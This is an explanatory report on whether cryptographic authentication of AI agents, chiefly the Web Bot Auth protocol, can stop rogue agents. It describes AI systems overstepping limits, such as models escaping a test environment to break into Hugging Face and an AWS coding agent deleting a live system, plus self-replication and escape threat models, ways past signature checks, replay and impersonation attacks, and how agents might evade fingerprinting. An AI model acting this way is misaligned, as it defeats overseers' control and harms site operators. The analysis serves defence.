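# Would cryptographic authentication of AI agents keep rogue agents out?

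## What counts as a rogue agent, and what authentication is asked to stop

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, running code and, increasingly, buying things. Its operator is the company or person who runs it and is responsible for it. Agent authentication gives agents credentials, usually cryptographic ones, so that a website or payment network can check who operates each one.

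The companies building these schemes present them as security measures. When Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, it told merchants that the protocol would let them tell approved shopping agents apart from "malicious automation and rogue bots". The protocol uses cryptographic signatures specific to each agent and follows Web Bot Auth, the draft internet standard for signed requests from bots and agents. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, reported that identity organisations were also working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents. These included GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide register of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards.

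Visa's claim combines two jobs, letting good agents through and keeping bad ones out. The first is easier, because a signature directly helps merchants avoid blocking legitimate purchases by mistake, which is the first difficulty on Visa's list for them. Keeping bad agents out is harder, because a merchant can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person, an ordinary bot or a rogue agent, and can't be sure that a signed agent will behave.

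### Three kinds of rogue agent

A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts without an accountable operator or against its operator's instructions. Some writers use narrower definitions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses "rogue AI" for systems that have escaped human control and pursue their own goals, and Gruetzemacher (2026), following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, concentrates on systems operating outside anyone's control. The wider definition suits the question of authentication better, because a shop that loses money to an agent has the same problem whether or not the agent had its own goals.

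The wider definition also avoids a dispute about motive. In 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. Under the wider definition they were rogue whatever their motive, because they went beyond the limits their operator had set. The cyber security professor Oli Buckley argued that the label did not fit, in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*.

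An escaped agent is a rogue agent that runs on computers no accountable operator controls. Nobody has confirmed a case. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorted rogue behaviour into breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of confinement, full escape and insider infiltration, and judged in October 2026 that only the first two had happened. In June, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Signals in the Noise* that AI systems had not fully shown the abilities needed to escape and then gather resources independently, but were quickly getting closer.

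A more ordinary rogue agent works inside a company with an operator, a job and valid access, but does something its operator did not want. Bollinger and colleagues gave this case priority for monitoring because it requires no new capability. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It decided that the efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, compare such systems to human insiders and regard the danger as already present.

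A criminal's agent also counts as rogue, even if it follows its instructions perfectly, because the person giving the instructions is not accountable for what it does. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation.

An agent can move from one of these cases to another over its life. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "launch-and-detach" pattern in which a developer releases an agent that can pay its own way, then loses interest or disappears. The agent is left without an operator, whether it began as somebody's project or somebody's crime.

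### Why an escaped agent needs accounts and money

In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), proposed a threat model for runaway AI systems called autonomous replication and adaptation. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the agent in this threat model makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, spends it on computing power, and creates copies of itself. The agent would not need to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could instead build a new agent on a model that a company sells over the internet.

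METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that METR's work treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

Qu and colleagues have since written that such an agent can fund itself when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is its total spending on running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that can fund itself still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires proof of identity, and whoever controls that account can switch it off. To get around this, the agent has to copy itself to other places. It survives through its copies if new ones start up faster than defenders take old ones down.

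Authentication could take effect at several points in this budget: the account with the hosting company, the account with the model provider, and the payment. Bollinger and colleagues emphasize the model provider most, since a small number of cloud companies handle the reasoning of nearly all frontier-level agents. An agent running a freely downloadable model on its own server doesn't need a model provider, but it still needs the server.

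Cryptocurrency weakens the control over payment, because a wallet belongs to whoever holds its key and no bank checks that holder's identity. Qu and colleagues name model services that accept cryptocurrency and point to cloud services that are beginning to. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is practically the same as acquiring resources.

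The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified tasks that include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 such tasks, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. AISI thought real-world success was unlikely then, because an agent would have to complete many steps in a row unnoticed. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

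Agents have since become better at copying AI models onto other machines. Air and colleagues had agents break into a deliberately vulnerable server, then install and start a working AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. In a separate trial, a small downloadable model copied itself across four machines on three continents in under three hours.

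These results show one limit of authentication, since an agent that seizes a server doesn't have to sign up with the hosting company. But each target had a single planted weakness and no defensive layers, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues expect finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. An agent that rents a server avoids that search but has to sign up, so a credential check might stop it.

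### Signatures, tokens and permissions

Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets its agent order a server from a hosting company. The firm first makes a signing key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, shows how the two keys work together. In this version, the signing key is 7, the public key is 3, and everyone does arithmetic modulo 33, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33.

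The agent's software condenses the text of the order, "one server for one month", into a number, say 4. It raises 4 to the power 7, which leaves a remainder of 16, and sends the order with the 16 attached. That 16 is the signature. The hosting company raises it to the power 3 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the order it received. If someone along the way had changed "one server" to "fifty servers", the text would condense to a different number and the match would fail. Anybody can run the check, but making the signature takes the signing key. (An outsider could work out the 7 in moments here. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

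A successful check shows that whoever signed this order could use the firm's signing key. It gives no evidence of which model wrote the order, whose wishes it serves, or what will run on the server afterwards.

Many systems use a simpler credential called a bearer token, a long secret string that works for whoever presents it. The hosting company might give one to the bookkeeping firm's agent at login, and the agent then sends it with every request. Anyone who copies the string can use it until it expires or the company cancels it. A signing key is safer because the agent sends only signatures, never the key, but a thief who gets the key can sign as freely as the firm. For purchases, card networks can issue payment tokens, which replace a card number and are limited to a given agent, merchant, amount or period.

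Everything so far concerns authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Deciding whether they may do what they ask is a separate step, called authorisation. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, observes that internet logins were built on the assumption that a human is at the keyboard, and check only that people are who they say they are. Confirming identity settles less when the user is an agent. The bookkeeping firm's agent can prove that it belongs to the firm and still order fifty servers that nobody there wanted.

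Developers have begun to build separate tools for these questions. Biometric Update's *Age of agentics prompts flurry of tools for governance accountability* quotes the promoters of the identity protocol x401, who say that x402 lets machines pay, x401 proves a person's identity, and AP2 and Verifiable Intent record the instructions and approvals behind a purchase. A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy.

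### Five ways past the gate

Suppose an escaped agent, in place of the bookkeeping firm, wants to rent a server. There is a harmless precedent for the purchase. Alby, a maker of bitcoin payment software, announced in 2026 that an agent had set up a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure in bitcoin. But if the hosting company checks agents' signatures, requires an account and takes payment by card, the escaped agent has five ways to proceed.

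1. It can send no signature. It presents itself as a person using a browser, or looks for a host that does not check. The outcome depends on how the host treats unsigned traffic, and many of its paying customers do not sign anything either.
2. It can steal a credential. With a copied signing key or bearer token, it looks to the host like an existing customer in good standing.
3. It can hijack a credentialed agent, one that holds a valid credential or whose provider signs its requests. Instructions hidden in a web page or an email, a technique known as prompt injection, may lead another company's agent to rent the server. No key leaves its owner, and every signature is genuine.
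4. It can obtain or rent an identity. It registers as a new operator under a false name, or pays someone who has already passed the checks to lend theirs.
5. It can already be a credentialed agent. Before its escape it worked for a company that had an account with the host, and it orders the server from there.

Which of these matters most depends on the kind of rogue agent. One that misbehaves inside a company has its credential from the start, so a better signature scheme won't stop it, though tighter permissions might. A criminal has a real name, and perhaps a bank account or an associate with a clean record, and so can get an identity fairly easily. The escaped agent has no legal identity, so it must deceive, steal from or pay someone who does, unless it can pass as an ordinary unsigned visitor or use access left over from its old job.

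### What "keeping out" could mean

The most demanding meaning of "keep out" is blocking, where the hosting company refuses the agent's order for a server. One careful company cannot block an agent across the whole web, because the agent needs only one host to accept its order.

Authentication might instead raise a rogue agent's costs. Stealing keys or borrowing identities takes money or effort, which adds to C in the agent's budget, so fewer agents break even. Sign-ups also become slower, so fewer copies start before defenders remove the old ones. Qu and colleagues expect centralised control to work in roughly this way, affecting how common self-funding agents are without ruling them out.

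A third aim is to limit the damage a rogue agent can do once it gets past authentication. If the payment token covers one month at one hosting company, a thief who takes it gets a month of server time, not the contents of a bank account. This aim applies best to the agent inside a company, because that agent will pass any identity check.

The last is tracing the agent afterwards. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026), written for GLEIF, presents identity chiefly as a way to find the organisation behind an agent and hold it accountable. Governments would want this too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need. Tracing works well when a company's own agent has misbehaved, because it leads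 to someone who can switch the agent off. Tracing an escaped agent may lead only to the firm that lost its key or the person who rented out their identity.

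## Checking a signed request

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, the procedure for signing requests from bots and agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current text, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

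*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2023) describes how to sign chosen parts of a web request, and the IETF published it as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Web Bot Auth builds on this standard, adding rules about which parts an agent must sign and where a site can find the agent's public key.

Sites have long recognised bots by their user agent, a line of text in which a program names itself, and by the internet address a request comes from. Any program can copy another's user agent. Addresses at cloud companies pass from one customer to the next, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date. A bot's operator could instead agree on a password with every site, but Meunier and Major consider that impractical beyond a few partnerships.

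### How the check works

A web request starts with a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form, and the path of the page on the site. The headers come next and are labelled lines of information about the request. A request that submits something, such as an order, also has a body, which holds the submitted data.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent requests the hosting company's price list. The firm has published its public keys in a key directory, a file at a fixed place on its website. The agent's software writes out the parts of the request that the signature will protect, along with the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text, called the signature base, and adds three headers to the request. Signature-Input lists the protected parts and the settings, Signature holds the signature, and Signature-Agent gives the address of the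 key directory.

The hosting company then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers and skips any signature that lacks the label "web-bot-auth", since other systems use RFC 9421 for other purposes.
2. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
3. It looks for the firm's key in its stored copy of the key directory. If it has no copy, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
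4. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received.
5. It tests the signature against the rebuilt text, using the public key.

If anyone has changed a protected part of the request in transit, the test fails. The hosting company and the firm don't need to have been in contact before, because the first request includes the location of the key.

### A request from ChatGPT

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, set up a web page that recorded every header it received, then told OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to visit it. Its user-agent header matched an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, although another header gave the operating system as Linux. A site that relied on the user agent would have taken the visitor for a person, but the signature headers identified it as ChatGPT.

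| Item | Value in the request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site name | simonwillison.net | Protected part: ties the signature to one site |
| Method | GET | Protected part: allows fetching only |
| Path | /test-url-context | Protected part: ties the signature to one page |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Protected part: tells the site where to find the keys |
| Created | 1754340838 | 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
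| Expires | 1754344438 | 21:53:58 UTC the same evening |
| Nonce | A long random string | Lets a site notice a second use |
| Key identifier | otMqcjr1… | Picks one key from the directory |

The times count seconds since the start of 1970. They are 3,600 seconds apart, so the signature was valid for an hour. According to the log, the request arrived about two seconds after it was created, with almost the whole hour left.

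OpenAI's software signed with Ed25519, a modern alternative to RSA that uses short keys. The key identifier is a thumbprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from the public key, so an operator cannot give its key the same identifier as someone else's.

The ticket seller SeatGeek built its own check for ChatGPT's requests. SeatGeek's *Chasing Signatures* reproduces a request from a week after Willison's, with a signature that covers the same four parts and is also valid for an hour. ChatGPT's Signature-Agent header then held a bare address, but signers must now label each address with the name of the signature it belongs to. Sites may still accept the older form.

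### What a copied signature is good for

Anyone who can read a signed request can copy its signature and send it again, which engineers call a replay. Encryption hides the headers from eavesdroppers on the network, so a replay would most likely come from a company that decrypts the request along the way. Willison's request passed through Cloudflare and the hosting company Heroku before it reached the log, and anyone who could read the log could also have copied the signature.

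A dishonest proxy could have used that copy to pass for ChatGPT and keep fetching the same page for the rest of the hour. It couldn't have used the signature to visit another site, open another page or submit a form.

Someone with a copy of a signed request could change anything the signature left out, including the query string, the part of a web address that carries search terms. In SeatGeek's example, a search for events within 50 miles of a given point, the signature does not protect the point or the distance. By changing them, that person could search the whole catalogue under ChatGPT's name.

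Meunier and Major require an agent to sign much less of a request than ChatGPT's software did. An agent complies if it signs only the site name and the Signature-Agent header. Until it expires, such a signature is valid for requests to any page on that site, with any method and contents. They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, but an agent whose signatures last longer still complies.

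Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent requests the price list at nine in the morning with a minimal signature that lasts a day. A dishonest proxy could attach that signature to an order for fifty servers until nine the next morning, and the order would pass the signature check. It would fail only if the hosting company also required something else, such as a login or a payment.

Signing the method and path doesn't protect the contents of an order from being changed. In the toy example, changing "one server" to "fifty servers" broke the signature because the firm had signed the text of the order. In a real web request, that text is usually in the body. Web Bot Auth protects the body only if the agent adds and signs another header, Content-Digest, which contains a fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory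 fingerprint would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise send as they go.

Replay is a smaller danger than a stolen signing key. To replay signatures, a rogue agent needs a supply of fresh ones, perhaps from a proxy or log it has broken into, and each works at a single site and usually expires within a day. With a stolen key, the agent can make new signatures on demand for every site that trusts the key.

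### Catching the second use

A nonce is a random value that an agent should use only once. A site that stores the nonces it has received can reject a signature the second time it arrives. Under the current draft, agents don't have to include a nonce and sites don't have to check one, but a site can refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes one.

The site must store each nonce until the signature expires, so longer-lived signatures require more storage. A site that receives 100 signed requests a second has to store 6,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, 360,000 if they last an hour and 8.64 million if they last a day.

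A large site also runs on many servers, and two copies of a request may reach different servers at the same moment. If each server looks up the nonce before either has recorded it, both copies get through. The servers therefore have to look up and record the nonce in one step, in a store they all share. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working design, part of a permission system for agents that uses a different signing method. Its gateway accepts messages up to 300 seconds old and records each nonce with a single command that fails if the nonce is already there.

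Cloudflare checks for repeated nonces in some signed requests. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* lists a nonce check among the steps Cloudflare runs for agents that shop through Visa and Mastercard, whose schemes reuse Web Bot Auth. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces in ordinary Web Bot Auth traffic and advises signers to keep signatures valid for only about a minute. ChatGPT's signatures in August 2025 were valid for about an hour.

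Nonces also fail when a site hires two or more companies to deliver its pages, as many large sites do. Each company decrypts the requests it handles. Hoyland and Patton, in *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, point out that a dishonest delivery company could copy a signed request and send it to a competitor that serves the same site. The companies do not share their records, so the competitor would not recognize the nonce as used and would accept the request. If the site charged agents $0.02 per request, 10,000 replays would add $200 to the bill of the agent's operator.

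A few days earlier, Patton, who works at Cloudflare, had warned the IETF's web standards group that RFC 9421 "may be insufficient for the security of the use case" (Patton, 2025). *HTTP Signature Component for TLS Channel Binding* (Hoyland and Patton, 2025) proposes tying each signature to one encrypted connection. The two ends of the connection can each calculate a secret value that no other connection shares, and the agent would include this value in the text it signs. A delivery company that forwarded the signature would have to open a new connection with a different value, so the check would fail.

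Connection binding would also block honest agents that reach the web through a decrypting proxy, because the proxy opens a new connection. Compatibility with proxies was one reason for choosing RFC 9421, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS*. Meunier and Major's September 2026 draft leaves out connection binding and refers readers to RFC 9421 for protection against replay, so a site with several delivery companies still has to trust all of them.

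### Who does the checking, and how often

A site can check signatures itself or leave the job to a proxy, such as Cloudflare, that stands in front of it. Rijo reports that most sites that check signatures use a proxy. A proxy can fetch each key directory once and use it for thousands of sites, but each site then has to trust the proxy's result. If the proxy changes a part of the request that the signature covers before passing it on, the site can't repeat the check. The site also has to make sure only the proxy can mark a request as verified.

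SeatGeek first tried to check signatures at Fastly, its proxy company, but Fastly's standard tools did not support Ed25519. SeatGeek then built the check into its own gateway, the software that receives requests before the rest of its systems. The check added 600 to 900 microseconds to each ChatGPT request, about 3% of the gateway's average delay. Requests without signature headers skip the check, so ordinary customers noticed no difference.

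To save that time, a site can check one signature and then give the agent a session token to present with its later requests. Like any bearer token, it could be stolen. Meunier and Major warn that the token also extends the original permission unless the site limits it to the signature's lifetime and scope. Under that limit, a token issued after Willison's request would have lasted an hour and opened one page, too little to be much use for a session. Each signature check takes less than a millisecond, so most sites have little reason to stop checking every request.

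### Mistakes in the checking software

SeatGeek's engineers made several small errors while building their check. They put quotation marks in the wrong places, included the query string in the path, and assumed that the protected parts always come in the same order. Each error produced a signature base slightly different from the one OpenAI had signed, so genuine requests failed. The engineers found the errors by comparing their signature base with the output of Cloudflare's reference software.

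Such errors are easy to make because RFC 9421 has both sides assemble the signed text from pieces of the request. In the IETF discussion of Patton's proposal, Demi Marie Obenour (2025) argued that this leaves much more room for mistakes, often exploitable ones, and cited the many vulnerabilities in software for signing XML, an older data format. Richer, one of the standard's authors, replied that they had chosen the design deliberately and tried to account for its trade-offs.

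SeatGeek's errors did not weaken security because they shut out real agents, and somebody was bound to notice. A mistake that lets impostors in can go unnoticed much longer, since every legitimate request still passes. Meunier and Major describe one that would let a rogue agent impersonate ChatGPT without stealing anything.

The agent makes a pair of keys and publishes the public key on a website it controls. It sends the target site a properly signed request, and the site stores the key. The agent then sends a second request, signed with the same key, but puts chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header. If the site looks for the key among those published at chatgpt.com, it does not find it and does not attribute the request to ChatGPT. But if the site searches all its stored keys by identifier alone, it finds the agent's key, confirms that the signature matches and records a visit from ChatGPT.

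OpenAI could not detect or stop this, because the site never consults OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key together. Meunier and Major give no figures on how many sites fail to do this.

Another mistake is to accept the sample keys printed in RFC 9421. They are meant for testing software, and the RFC includes the signing keys, so anyone can sign with them.

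Stored keys can also become outdated. SeatGeek's published sample code has OpenAI's key written into it, with an expiry date almost three days before the request the code checks. SeatGeek planned to refresh its keys in live use, but a site that copied the sample unchanged would keep accepting the key after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so an operator can withdraw a key only by removing it from the directory.

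Fetching a directory is itself risky because an unknown sender chose the address. An attacker could give an address inside the site's private network, or one that returns an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch.

Sometimes the fetch fails because the operator's website is down. The site then has an unverified request, which Meunier and Major want it to treat differently from an invalid one, as one piece of evidence among others about the visitor. SeatGeek is stricter in production and rejects signatures it can't verify. That makes impersonation harder, but if OpenAI's directory went down for long enough, SeatGeek would turn away the real ChatGPT as well.

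### What a valid signature proves

If every step succeeds, the check shows that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the protected parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

An escaped agent could meet the standard using its own key. It would need a domain name and somewhere to put a key directory, and it could then sign its requests to the hosting company. The signatures would be valid, but the company would learn only that the visitor controls a key at an unfamiliar address. If the company blocked that address, the agent could set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

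Recognition is still useful against a rogue agent that wants to pass for someone else. If the site avoids the mistakes above, an agent without OpenAI's signing key can't produce a new request that verifies as ChatGPT's. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Hoyland warned at a working group meeting in November 2025 that anyone can publish anyone else's public key on their own website. An impostor could list OpenAI's key in its own directory and appear to be the source of ChatGPT's requests. To prevent this, the current draft requires agents to sign the Signature-Agent header, so a request that OpenAI signed for chatgpt.com cannot verify under another address.

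At the same meeting Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity, or only use it as a poor substitute for knowing how the bot will behave. A site can record how requests from one address have behaved, which helps with a crawler that does the same job every day. The record is less useful for a general-purpose agent, because the next request may come from a different user with a different purpose. SeatGeek kept all its other defences because a compromised or badly built agent could still send malicious requests, and those defences can stop a request even when its signature is valid.

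ChatGPT's signature is the same whether the person giving the instructions is a customer or a criminal. Meunier and Major leave user authentication out of the protocol, and advise against keys tied to individuals because sites could use such keys to track people. Cloudflare has since tried to address this with a Hashed User ID, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. This code lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users.

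A signature does not even prove that an AI model took part, since an ordinary script can sign with an agent's key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a separate test for this, using reading-comprehension questions that are easy for language models and hard for simple programs. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using about 1,650 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question. The test could keep simple scripts out of services meant for agents, but a rogue agent would pass it because it also runs on a language model.

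## Deciding what to do with requests that carry no signature

A rogue agent that expects to fail a signature check can send its requests unsigned, as people's browsers do. If the hosting company serves unsigned requests as readily as signed ones, its signature checks won't keep any agent out.

In their draft of Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major let agents choose whether to sign requests and let each site choose how to treat unsigned ones. They warn that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. They think the draft gives sites no reason to treat unsigned requests differently, though it allows them to.

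### Four policies for unsigned visitors

The hosting company could serve all unsigned visitors. It could challenge them, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It could limit them to low-risk pages, so they can read the price list but not order a server. Or it could refuse them altogether.

The draft also lets a site answer an unsigned request with an error and ask for a signature. Any agent with a key can then sign and try again. Rogue agents can have keys too, so the company gains little unless it accepts requests only from operators it already trusts. The example below assumes that it does.

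Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 unsigned visitors reach the company's website in a week. Of these, 9,000 are people, 990 are honest agents and 10 are rogue agents. A tenth of the people and of the honest agents want to order a server, as do all the rogue agents. If the company challenges everyone, 5% of the people, half of the honest agents and 30% of the rogue agents fail or give up. The rate is lower for rogue agents than for honest ones on the assumption that rogue agents try harder.

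| Policy | People turned away | Honest agents turned away | Rogue agents stopped | People turned away per rogue agent stopped | Honest agents turned away per rogue agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Challenge | 450 | 495 | 3 | 150 | 165 |
| Limit to low-risk pages | 900 | 99 | 10 | 90 | 9.9 |
| Refuse | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | 900 | 99 |

Limiting unsigned visitors stops as many rogue agents as refusing those visitors entirely, and it turns away a tenth as many people, because those who only want to read the price list still can. But the 900 people it does turn away came to buy. No hosting company would accept that, so it would offer another way to order, perhaps through an account that requires a phone number or an identity document. Rogue agents can try that route too, so the result depends on how well the company vets its customers.

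The rarer rogue agents are, the more people each of these policies turns away for every rogue agent it stops. If the 10,000 visitors included one rogue agent instead of ten, that ratio would be about ten times as high.

Many companies offer an API, an interface meant for programs, alongside their website, and refusing unsigned requests is much less disruptive on the API. Requiring a trusted credential there would turn away almost no people, and honest agents could register for one. However, a rogue agent that can operate a browser could still use the website.

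Sites already refuse many of the bots they recognise. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, reports that 37% of crawler requests got a "4xx" error in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. These errors cover missing pages as well as refusals, so the refusal rate is lower. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate controls for search bots, agents and bots that collect training data, and a way to protect pages that carry advertising. A site can apply such rules only to visitors that it or Cloudflare has identified as bots.

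Many sites have no visible bot protection. TechnologyChecker examined 29.9 million live web domains in September 2026 and found a bot-protection product on 5.7 million of them, or about 19%. Most of those used reCAPTCHA, Google's challenge service, which often protects only a contact form.

### How much traffic is signed, and how much is automated

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests are unsigned.

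The evidence on signing covers individual products. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, and Google signs some of its agent traffic. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven web-browsing agents and named four that do not take part in Web Bot Auth: Perplexity's Comet, the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern, and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI therefore signs for one of its agents but not for another. A site that refused all unsigned agents would turn away products from well-known companies.

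Some agents may stay unsigned for privacy. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones, and to limit how many requests bots make, without linking each request to a particular sender. This might lead more of the honest agents to present a credential, but a site would still have to decide what to do with visitors that present none.

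Two of Cloudflare's estimates of automated traffic are easy to confuse. In early June 2026, bots made 57.2% of requests for HTML, the files that contain the text and structure of web pages, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). Over the same month, bots made 34.8% of all web requests, by TechnologyChecker's count from Cloudflare's data. That share rose to 35.5% in the third quarter.

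The figures differ because opening a page usually takes more than one request. When a person opens the hosting company's price list, the browser fetches the HTML and then the page's images, fonts and scripts. A simple crawler may fetch only the HTML. The two June figures are consistent if people generate about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do. Bots can then make most page requests even though people make most requests overall.

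Cloudflare's publications sometimes leave out this distinction. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) makes a similar statement about traffic to the sites Cloudflare serves. Both statements are true of page requests but not of all requests.

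Neither figure counts rogue agents, and most bots have nothing to do with them. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were collecting data to train AI models. Agents that click links and fill in forms are growing much faster, by 7,851% in a year according to the security company HUMAN. But Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data. A rogue agent could also be missing from the bot share, because Cloudflare counts an agent as a person if it imitates one well enough to pass Cloudflare's detection.

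The bot share also changes when Cloudflare changes how it sorts traffic. On 24 September 2026 it rose by about two percentage points, with simultaneous jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, since bots in unrelated countries were unlikely to change their behaviour on the same day. A shift of that size would make even a large increase in rogue agents hard to detect.

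### Recognising agents without signatures

A site that wants to treat unsigned agents differently from people has to tell them apart by other means, such as fingerprinting. Fingerprinting combines many small details of a visit, including how the browser sets up its encrypted connection, which headers it sends, and how the visitor types and moves the mouse. Two studies in 2026 found that it easily recognises current agents that make no effort to hide.

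Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test website with tasks designed to bring out differences in behaviour. For example, one page had a button that appeared only when the mouse hovered over a panel, and another showed a pop-up a few seconds after a click. They sent six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the browsing agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) and three conventional crawlers through the site 30 times each. They also recruited 30 people. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort visits into categories, and tested it on visits not used in training.

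The classifier identified 86% of visits correctly from the timing of requests alone, 82% from the headers, and 77% from the encrypted connection, where Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same. It identified every visit by an agent or a person when it used the record of clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements. Kang and colleagues left crawlers out of this result because crawlers don't run the script that records behaviour, but the classifier had already identified every crawler visit from the connection and header details.

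The result has some weaknesses. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the connection details may have identified that laptop rather than people in general. This matters less for the perfect score, because behaviour alone was enough to produce it. After three requests, however, the classifier scored only a little above 60% (100% is perfect), and a site that wants to block an agent before it does anything has to decide at about that point.

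Wang and colleagues tested more visits and more varied computers. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own machines. The classifier scored 0.82 out of 1 using details of the browser and computer, more than 0.999 using behaviour, and 1 using both.

The agents behaved very differently from people. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to where they would click, while people's pointers travelled across the screen. Some agents pasted whole passages into a form or filled it in without any keystrokes. Those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys, far less than any person.

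When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. A shop or a hosting company would therefore need to train a detector on its own pages and retrain it as agents change. Skyvern produced keystrokes when it typed in one of the two studies and almost none in the other, perhaps because the studies used different versions.

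Neither study tested agents that were trying to look human. Wang and colleagues ran the products as supplied and expect an arms race as agents learn to imitate people. Kang and colleagues discuss how an agent might disguise itself but leave testing this to future work. They acknowledge that their method could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

Some of the signs that give an agent away look easy to hide. Browser Use's published code sets the pause between keystrokes at 18 milliseconds, and anyone who runs the program can change that number. In the forum task, Claude switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys when a written instruction told it to type, though it still typed far too fast for a person. Kang and colleagues consider the encrypted connection the hardest detail to fake, but an agent that drives an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer doesn't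 need to fake it. Realistic mouse movements and reading pauses are probably harder, and they would slow the agent down, which would raise its costs a little.

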